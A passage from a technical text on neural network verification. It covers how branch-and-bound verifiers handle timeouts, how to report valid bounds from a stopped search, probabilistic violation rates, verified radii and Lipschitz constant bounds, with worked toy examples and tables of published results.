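| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
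| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

In the first pair, the standard network's proved robustness is almost six percentage points higher, but the wide network may still be more robust because its range extends further at both ends. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so these measurements do not show which network is more robust in any of the three.

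The timeout rate also understates how often the search fails, because it includes images that the network misclassifies, which are their own counterexamples and need no search. At 2/255, the search timed out on 1,433 (16.8%) of the 8,537 images that the wide CIFAR-10 network classifies correctly.

Some researchers, including Wang and colleagues, already report both the accuracy they could verify and an upper bound from a gradient-based attack. On some networks the two are nearly equal. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* instead excludes timeouts from its robustness statistics, and these made up 1% to 5% of cases in its main results. If 5% of cases time out and 80% of the rest are robust, the true robust share can be anywhere from 76% to 81%.

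Longer limits can narrow the range, but the gain may be small. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared training methods by plotting ordinary accuracy against proved robust accuracy and keeping the networks that no other network beat on both. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds preserved these sets of best networks. For one training method, verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours. They conclude that researchers should train networks that are quick to verify instead of raising the limit to prove a few more images robust. This advice is reasonable for comparing what a verifier can prove, but the results do not show that the ranking would stay the same if the undecided images counted too.

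### Stopping a search that will not finish

Much of the computation in verification studies produces no answer. On one set of 500 image-classification instances, α,β-CROWN solved 193 within a limit of ten minutes. The other 307 used about 51.2 of the 51.7 hours of GPU time. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, try to recognise such runs early and stop them.

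One method checks a run every ten seconds to predict whether it will time out. It uses fixed features, such as the number of unstable ReLUs, the first lower bound and how close an attack came to changing the label. It also uses features that change during the search, including the number of subproblems, the share already proved, the depth of the tree, the current global bounds and the time taken by the last batch. Each checkpoint has its own random forest, a classifier that combines 200 decision trees, trained on earlier runs. If the classifier's confidence that the run will time out exceeds a threshold θ, the method stops the run and returns "unknown". A wrong prediction can therefore stop a run that would have finished, but it cannot make the verifier return a false result.

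Kaulen and colleagues tested the method on three verifiers and up to 11 sets of instances, with θ = 0.99 and a limit of 600 seconds. Running time fell by 64% on average. The verifiers had solved 13,348 instances without early stopping, and the method lost 41 of them. Lower thresholds save more time and lose more answers, as the totals for α,β-CROWN show:

| Threshold θ | GPU hours | Instances solved |
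|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 325.8 | 5,785 |
| 0.99 | 71.4 | 5,768 |
| 0.9 | 48.9 | 5,744 |
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 5,625 |

Ten of the 17 answers lost at θ = 0.99 came from one network. α,β-CROWN had solved 979 of its 980 instances, so the classifiers had only one timeout to learn from. Lost answers also widen the range for robust accuracy. On a fully connected digit classifier, setting θ = 0.5 cut the time from 41.3 to 10.3 hours but raised the undecided share of correctly classified images from 19.0% to 22.5%.

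These savings come from a simulation on recorded runs and leave out the time needed to produce the training data. Each classifier was trained on four-fifths of the instances in a set, after the verifier had run them all without early stopping. A user who first had to run 800 of 1,000 instances this way could save time only on the last 200. At the table's rate for θ = 0.99, the overall saving would be about 16%. The method would save more if classifiers trained on one network worked on another, but Kaulen and colleagues trained and tested them separately for each set and each verifier.

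For α,β-CROWN, the most useful features were the number of subproblems and the global lower bound. The number of unstable ReLUs, which determines the worst-case size of the tree, contributed little. Kaulen and colleagues suggest that ten minutes is too short to explore the whole tree anyway. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) finds that timeouts can depend on combinations of instance features, such as the share of unstable ReLUs together with a measure of how many input directions affect the output.

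A prediction of this kind applies to only one time limit. It does not establish whether the search would eventually end, or when. Kaulen and colleagues also tried to predict the running time itself after the first ten seconds, but the results did not generalise well enough to be useful. Changing the limit can also change the search. On two of their networks, α,β-CROWN spent the first 40% of its time limit on mixed-integer programming, so under the same rule, raising the limit from 600 to 1,000 seconds would extend that phase from 240 to 400 seconds.

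### Is "complete" still a useful word?

The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes verifiers as usually giving up one of three requirements: soundness, completeness or termination in a reasonable time. With a complete branch-and-bound algorithm, the user makes this choice by deciding whether to set a time limit. A limit leaves some instances undecided, but the search may take far too long without one.

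The word "complete" is still defensible as a description of the algorithm. In the 2025 competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, PyRAT's developers call their tool complete for ReLU networks because it will always return true or false "given enough time". A user can therefore expect that a longer run may turn a timeout into an answer. A longer run will not resolve an "unknown" from SuperSimple, since more running time cannot improve plain bound propagation, as Wang and colleagues note. The difference is visible on the competition's LinearizeNN benchmark, where the average time limit was 15 minutes. The verifier nnenum, whose developers stress its completeness, solved all 60 instances, and SuperSimple solved 15.

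The objection is that users only ever see limited runs, and the completeness theorem guarantees almost nothing about those. On the CORA benchmark, with about 30 seconds per instance, nnenum, the complete tool of the two, solved 22 of 180 instances, while SuperSimple solved 147. Both proved 21 specifications, but SuperSimple found 126 counterexamples and nnenum found one. A user who chose nnenum for its guarantee would have learned much less. Papers on certified training also describe robust accuracy as measured by "complete verification", so a reader could take 60.28% as the wide network's true robust accuracy when it may be as high as 74.61%.

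The objection to calling these verifiers "complete" carries more weight for published results. A longer run is guaranteed to produce an answer only if the tool uses exact arithmetic and solves every fully split leaf exactly. Many tools do not, so some timeouts would remain "unknown" however long the user waited. "Complete" can still describe the algorithm, provided that anyone reporting its results also gives the time limit, the machine and the number of undecided instances.

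## The bound a verifier can report when stopped early

When a verifier times out, its global lower bound still holds for every input in C, so the run has usually proved something about f. If that bound is −0.02, the verifier has proved that f is at least −0.02 on C, but not that f is at least 0.

Wang and colleagues deliberately stop β-CROWN's branch-and-bound early and report the bound reached so far. In their tests, this proved more images robust than a method based on semidefinite programming, a relaxation that is usually tighter but very slow. β-CROWN took about a thousandth of the time.

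### Why the bound is valid at every moment

The global lower bound is valid after any number of splits, as long as every leaf's bound is correct. This is because the leaves cover C, and on each leaf f is at least that leaf's bound. Splitting a leaf preserves the cover because the parts together cover the leaf.

The toy network of Bunel and colleagues has the output y = −max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, −x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −2 and 2, and the claim is that y stays above −5. The first section listed interval bounds on f = y + 5 for this network. Subtracting 5 gives the bounds on y, and the search then runs as follows:

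| Splits made | Bounds on the leaves | Global lower bound | Incumbent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | −6, −6 | −6 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | −6, −4, −4 | −6 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | −4, −4, −4, −4 | −4 | −2 | 2 |

A user who stops the search after the second split has a proof that y is at least −6 everywhere. This bound is correct, since the minimum is −4, but it is too weak to prove that y > −5. It does prove that y > c for every c below −6. The search has also found an input where y = −2, which disproves y > c for every c from −2 upwards. Thresholds from −6 up to, but not including, −2 are still open.

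To report a valid bound when stopped early, the verifier has to keep a subproblem's bound until every part of it has its own. The loop takes a subproblem off its list before bounding the parts, so if a timeout interrupts the third split, the list may hold only the two leaves with a bound of −4. Reporting −4 would be correct only by luck, because the search has no bound better than −6 for half of the region. Keeping the parent's bound matters more on a GPU, where De Palma and colleagues process batches of 100 to 1,600 subproblems at once.

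A single wrong leaf bound can also make the global bound wrong. Bunel and colleagues write that a linear program gives a lower bound of −3 on y for the toy network. This must be a slip, because y is −4 at the corner (2, 2), and the triangle relaxation also gives −4. A verifier that stored −3 would report it as a proven bound, and processing other leaves would never reveal the error.

The verifier can often stop early within a leaf too. De Palma and colleagues compute each bound from a set of multipliers, and any values of the multipliers give a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any step. With a linear-programming solver, whether stopping early gives a valid bound depends on the method. The dual simplex method approaches the optimum from below and can supply a valid bound before it finishes, but the primal simplex method approaches it from above, so its intermediate values are not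 lower bounds. When De Palma and colleagues cut off a dual simplex solver after a fixed time, the bounds became much worse and the running time hardly changed, because each step was slow.

### When the bound can fall

A valid bound can still get worse as the search continues. De Palma and colleagues write that a subproblem's lower bound is guaranteed to be at least as tight as its parent's. This is true for interval arithmetic, because narrower input ranges give narrower ranges in every layer. It is also true for the triangle relaxation if the solver finds the exact optimum and the bounds on ReLU inputs never loosen, because the new triangles then lie inside the old ones.

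Splitting can loosen the global lower bound in some methods that choose their bounding lines by a rule of thumb. CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation that De Palma and colleagues use in their verifier, bounds an unstable ReLU from below with a line of slope 1 if u ≥ −l and slope 0 otherwise. For f(x) = max(0, x) with x between −3 and 2, the rule gives slope 0 and a lower bound of 0, which is the exact minimum. If the range is then split in half at −0.5, the rule gives slope 1 on the part from −0.5 to 2, where the bound is −0.5. The global lower bound therefore falls from 0 to −0.5, and it takes two more splits to get back to 0.

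Activation splitting can have the same effect. On the network max(0, x) − max(0, x) + 0.25 from the section on activation splitting, splitting the first ReLU lowered the bound from −0.25 to −0.75.

The remedy is to give each part the larger of its own bound and its parent's. The parent's bound is valid there because the part lies inside the parent. Splitting a leaf then never produces a part with a lower bound than the leaf had, so the global lower bound never falls. This requires one comparison per part. In the second example, β-CROWN can also restore the bound without this comparison, but only if its gradient steps find a multiplier of 0.5, which brings the bounds of both parts back to −0.25.

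If a tool does not keep the parent's bound on each leaf, its user can still keep the highest global lower bound seen so far, because earlier bounds remain valid. Keeping the parent's bound is at least as good and sometimes better, because it preserves progress on individual leaves.

### The gap

The gap is the difference between the incumbent and the global lower bound. The general loop of Bunel and colleagues stops when this gap is at most ε. With ε = 4, the toy search would stop after two splits, when the minimum of f = y + 5 is known to lie between −1 and 3. This interval contains 0, so the search would stop without deciding the claim.

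A small enough ε always settles the sign. Write L for the global lower bound, U for the incumbent and m for the margin. When the loop stops, U − L ≤ ε. If m is at least ε, then

L ≥ U − ε ≥ m − ε ≥ 0,

which proves the specification. If m is below −ε, the same reasoning gives U ≤ L + ε ≤ m + ε < 0, so the incumbent is a counterexample. In the toy network m = 1, and any ε up to 1 would do. But choosing ε this way requires knowing roughly how large the margin is, and on a tie no ε is small enough.

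A wide gap can come from a loose lower bound or a poor incumbent. After three splits, the lower bound in the table is already exact, so the whole gap of 2 comes from the incumbent. When the lower bound has stalled, a few minutes of gradient-based search for a lower value of f may be a better use of time than more splits.

The pseudocode of Bunel and colleagues returns the incumbent when it finishes. If the gap is at most ε, subtracting ε from the incumbent gives a valid lower bound. If a timeout stops the loop early, the output for other inputs may be lower than the incumbent by an amount that ε does not limit. In the toy search, the incumbent is −2 when y can be as low as −4. A user who needs a guarantee after a timeout therefore needs the lower bound instead.

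### Why a finished proof can report a poor margin

A verifier that seeks only the sign of the margin stops working on a leaf as soon as the leaf's lower bound on the margin reaches 0, so the final bound mostly reflects where the search happened to stop. For the claim y > −9 about the toy network, the first bound on y, −8, is already enough. The verifier stops without splitting and has proved a margin of 1, although the true margin is 5. For the claim y > −7, it would stop after one split, again with a proved margin of 1, although the true margin is 3.

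Some verifiers do not have even this number. Bunel and colleagues point out that a verifier can replace the bound on a leaf with a simpler test of whether the relaxed problem allows any output below 0. This test gives a yes or no answer without a bound. A verifier that starts its incumbent at 0 and throws away the bounds of discarded leaves is similarly limited, since an empty list proves only that f is at least 0.

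In one comparison, Bunel and colleagues ask a mixed-integer solver to minimise the output but interrupt it as soon as it finds a negative value. That value shows that the specification fails, but the worst violation may be much larger.

To find a lower bound on the margin m, a user can ask the verifier to prove that f ≥ t for some positive t. This new problem has margin m − t, which approaches zero as t approaches m. In experiments with synthetic specifications, Bunel and colleagues found that problems with small margins, positive or negative, were much harder than those with large ones. Finding a precise margin can therefore take far longer than getting the original yes-or-no answer.

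### Which leaf to split next

The global lower bound is the smallest bound on any leaf, so it can rise only when the verifier improves a leaf with that bound. Bunel and colleagues therefore always pick the leaf with the lowest bound, and De Palma and colleagues pick a batch of leaves with the lowest bounds. If several leaves share the lowest bound, the verifier has to improve all of them before the global bound rises. This is why the second split of the toy network left the global bound at −6.

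Depth-first search can leave the global lower bound unchanged forever. Suppose a search for the exact minimum of y splits the left half of the region first and then always moves to the box at the corner (−2, −2). However small that box becomes, its interval bound is −4 and the value at its centre is slightly above −4, so the search can never discard the box and keeps halving it. The right half, whose bound is −6, is never split, so the global lower bound stays at −6. Splitting the leaf with the lowest bound first raises the global bound to −4 after three splits.

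If a specification holds, the order in which the verifier splits subproblems does not change the total number of splits needed to prove it, as long as each subproblem is bounded and split the same way regardless of when it is reached. The verifier must eventually split every subproblem with a negative bound. A user who may have to stop early can therefore split the worst leaf first without adding splits to the full proof, although this order needs more memory than depth-first search.

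Even with the best order, the bound can stay constant for a long time and then improve at the next split. In the section on input splitting, we used the example f(x, y) = |x − y| on the unit square, where the boxes along the diagonal all have similar bounds. After 253 splits, the global lower bound is −1/128. The next 255 splits do not change it, because some box on the diagonal still has the old bound. The 509th split raises it to −1/256.

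De Palma and colleagues also vary the number of iterations spent on each bound. Splits tend to improve the bound less as the tree gets deeper, so spending more iterations on each leaf eventually becomes better. Their verifier keeps a running average of the improvement per split. It compares this with the gain from extra iterations on a test subproblem, divided by how many times longer they take. Suppose recent splits gained 0.01 on average, and a setting that takes four times as long improves the test bound by 0.05. The scaled gain is 0.05/4 = 0.0125, which exceeds 0.01, so the verifier switches to the slower setting.

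### What tools report at a timeout

Many verifiers compute the global lower bound but do not report it. α,β-CROWN tracks it during the search, but the competition requires only a verdict, with a counterexample if the specification fails. A run stopped at a bound of −0.0001 therefore gets the same result as one stopped at −50.

Mixed-integer solvers provide more information when stopped early. When Gurobi reaches a time limit, the user can still read the best bound (ObjBound) and the value of the best solution found (ObjVal). If the solver is minimising f, these are the global lower bound and the incumbent value, subject to the tolerances described earlier. If the problem is instead a search for any input with f below 0, with nothing to minimise, the best bound gives no information about f. Bunel and colleagues recommend explicit minimisation, though their reason is that it worked better in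 practice.

Gurobi's default stopping rule is also better suited to finding a sign than a fixed ε. It stops when the gap is at most 0.01% of the size of the incumbent, so the lower bound is at least 1.9998 for an incumbent of 2 and at least 0.0019998 for an incumbent of 0.002. Whenever the incumbent is positive, the lower bound is positive. The only difficult case is an incumbent of exactly 0, which is again a tie.

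### The probability of a violation

A specification may fail on only a small part of C, and a user may want to know how small. Boetius and colleagues compute bounds on the probability p that f(x) ≥ 0 when x follows a known distribution. Their verifier, PV, halves boxes as usual and computes both a lower and an upper bound on f over each box. It starts with 0 ≤ p ≤ 1. If the lower bound on f over a box is at least 0, PV adds the box's probability to the lower bound on p. If the upper bound on f is negative, PV subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound on p. PV therefore counts undecided boxes as violating the specification in the lower bound on p and as satisfying it in the upper bound.

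Both bounds on p are therefore valid at any time, and neither can get worse, because PV only adds to the lower bound and subtracts from the upper bound. PV works first on the boxes with the largest probability, since deciding those would narrow the range most.

The toy network shows how the range shrinks. Let both inputs be uniformly distributed and let the claim be y ≥ −3.2. It fails in two small triangles at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), which make up 4% of the square. Interval arithmetic on equal boxes gives:

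| Side of a box | Proved to violate | Undecided | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 12.5% | 0–12.5% |
| 1/2 | 0% | 9.4% | 0–9.4% |
| 1/4 | 2.3% | 5.5% | 2.3–7.8% |
| 1/8 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.9–5.5% |

The undecided boxes lie along the two lines where y = −3.2. Eventually, each halving of their sides halves their total area, but some always remain because no finite set of boxes fits a slanted line exactly.

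PV can use such ranges to settle claims about probabilities. In one application, a network decides whom to hire, and the share of applicants it accepts from a disadvantaged group must be at least 80% of the share it accepts from an advantaged group. Suppose PV has shown that the first share is between 42% and 48% and the second between 50% and 55%. The ratio is between 0.76 (42/55) and 0.96 (48/50), so the claim is undecided. If further splitting narrows the shares to 44–46% and 51–53%, the ratio is at least 0.83 (44/53), and PV has proved the claim.

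Boetius and colleagues prove that the two bounds on p converge to the true value under four conditions. The bounds on f must become exact as boxes shrink to points. The splitting rule must keep shrinking every side of the boxes. The search must eventually reach every box that has positive probability. The set of inputs where f is 0 must have probability 0. Under these conditions, PV can decide every claim about p unless p equals the threshold in the claim, such as "p is at least 0.9" when p is exactly 0.9.

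The last condition excludes some simple networks. One example is f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x) with x uniform between −1 and 1. Here f is 0 everywhere, so p is 100%. Interval arithmetic decides the left half, where both ReLUs are inactive. On any box of width h in the right half, it gives bounds of −h and h, so the range for p stays at 50–100% however often the boxes are split. Boetius and colleagues call the condition only mildly restrictive, since a user can ask for f ≥ ε instead of f ≥ 0. For this network, that changes p from 100% to 0%, however small ε is. Asking for f ≥ −ε would leave p at 100% and let the search finish.

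In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues choose the input to halve by estimating which choice would improve the bounds most. This worked best, but it does not guarantee that every side keeps shrinking, which the splitting condition requires. A variant that regularly halves the longest side instead does meet the condition, and they report that it performed comparably.

### The share of the region

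With a uniform distribution, the probability of a violation is the share of C on which the specification fails. Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli (2023), in *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing*, call this share the violation rate and use it to rank networks that all violate the same specification. Computing it exactly is #P-complete, and the verifier must settle every leaf instead of stopping at the first counterexample, as an ordinary verifier can.

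Their tool adds up the sizes of the boxes on which every input violates the specification. If a user stops it early, the running total is a valid lower bound on the violation rate, and adding the undecided share gives an upper bound. Because boxes cannot fit a slanted boundary, the final total can be exact only down to some smallest box size. Marzari and colleagues estimate the running time for five inputs, each halved 12 times, at 5 seconds per box. They get 5 × 2¹² boxes and about 28 hours, but they add the box counts for each input when they should multiply them. The full grid has 2⁶⁰ boxes, about 10¹⁸, and a search is feasible only because it does not split most of the input space that finely.

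Boetius and colleagues compared PV's partial results with the complete counts of Marzari and colleagues on three ACAS Xu networks that violate the same specification:

| Result | Network 4,3 | Network 4,9 | Network 5,8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV after 10 seconds | 0.17–2.92% | 0–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| PV after 1 minute | 0.61–2.26% | 0–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| PV after 1 hour | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
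| Complete count | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| Time for the complete count | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

After one minute, PV had shown that network 5,8 violates the specification more often than network 4,9, because its ranges for the two violation rates narrowly avoid overlapping at 1.55%. It took longer to determine which of 5,8 and 4,3 violates the specification more often. PV ran on the less powerful machine, so its hardware gave it no advantage in the time comparison.

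ε-ProVe, a tool based on sampling, gives an upper bound that is correct with 99.9% confidence. For network 5,8 it reported 4.52% after 57 seconds. PV had proved a limit of 4.13% after 10 seconds, with no chance of error from sampling. For network 4,9, sampling was better at first, with a limit of 0.73% after 20 seconds, when PV had reached only 1.55% after a full minute.

A specification can be false even when a verifier proves it on almost all of the input region. The network in the first section that dips below 0 only near x = 0.3 satisfies f ≥ 0 on 99.9999% of its input range. A list of failed boxes also doesn't give the violation rate. In the lane-marker study by Serrano and colleagues, the solver proved 218 of 400 cells and found a counterexample in 56. If the cells are equal in size, the specification holds on at least 54.5% of the region. The 56 cells don't show that it fails on 14%,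 because the violation may cover only a small part of each cell.

### The largest verified radius

A natural measure of robustness is how far the inputs can move from x* before the specification fails. A common way to find this distance is binary search on the radius r of the box around x*. A proof raises the lower limit, and a counterexample reduces the upper limit to its own distance from x*, which is often less than the radius the user tested.

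Take the toy network again, with x* = (0, 0) and the claim y ≥ −3.2. The lowest value of y within distance r is −2r, so the claim holds up to r = 1.6, and the margin at radius r is 3.2 − 2r. Binary search starting from the range 0 to 2 tests these radii:

| Radius tested | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | Holds |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | Holds |
| 1.75 | −0.3 | Fails |
| 1.625 | −0.05 | Fails |
| 1.5625 | 0.075 | Holds |

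The binary search narrows in on the boundary between properties that hold and properties that fail, so its later runs tend to be the hardest. Bunel and colleagues took 500 test problems from such a search on a network that predicts vehicle collisions. Some were so close to the boundary that a general-purpose solver returned several false counterexamples.

With input bisection, a single unfinished run on a large region can also give a radius. If every undecided or violating box is at least a distance d from x*, the specification holds everywhere within distance d. In the toy example, let C have radius 2 and cut it into boxes of side 1/2. The nearest undecided boxes start at distance 1.5, so the specification holds up to that distance. The centre of the corner box, (1.75, 1.75), is a counterexample, so the limit is below 1.75. This one search finds the same range as the first three runs of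 the binary search. For this to work, the verifier has to continue after finding a counterexample, and it should split the undecided box nearest to x* first.

### The Lipschitz constant

A smaller Lipschitz constant is better, so a search stopped early has to report an upper bound on it. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) computes the constant for ReLU networks by activation splitting.

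On a fully split leaf, the network is linear and its Lipschitz constant is the norm of its slope matrix. On any other leaf, each unstable ReLU has slope 0 at some inputs and slope 1 at others. LipBaB represents that slope by the interval [0, 1] and multiplies the layers using interval arithmetic. This gives a range for each entry of the slope matrix, and the largest absolute values in those ranges give an upper bound on the norm. For max(0, x) − max(0, x), interval arithmetic puts the slope between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, so the first bound is 1. After a split at x = 0, both ReLUs have a fixed state on each side, and the bound drops to the true value, 0.

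The largest upper bound on any leaf is valid for the whole region, for the same reason that the smallest lower bound on f is. Splitting never loosens it, because each split replaces an interval from 0 to 1 with a single number, which can only narrow the results. LipBaB always splits the leaf with the largest upper bound. Fully split leaves also provide a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, so a user can choose a factor k and stop as soon as the upper bound is at most k times the lower bound.

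LipBaB's search is finite. It splits a leaf only if both parts contain inputs, so if the network has p linear pieces on a region, the search creates at most 2p − 1 subproblems.

Bhowmick and colleagues report how the bound improved on a network with ten inputs and three layers of 30 ReLUs, measuring distances as sums of absolute differences:

| Time | Upper bound | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 131.7 | Valid bound only |
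| 9.4 s | 33.9 | At most 2 times the true constant |
| 22.2 s | 25.9 | At most 1.5 times the true constant |
| 56.0 s | 19.4 | Exact |

About 87% of the improvement came in the first sixth of the running time. An early bound also gives a robustness guarantee, though over a smaller radius. If f is 2 at x* and a verifier has shown that the Lipschitz constant of f is at most 33.9, f cannot reach 0 within 2/33.9, or 0.059, of x*, as long as the search covered that neighbourhood. Lowering the bound to 19.4 would extend the radius to 0.103.
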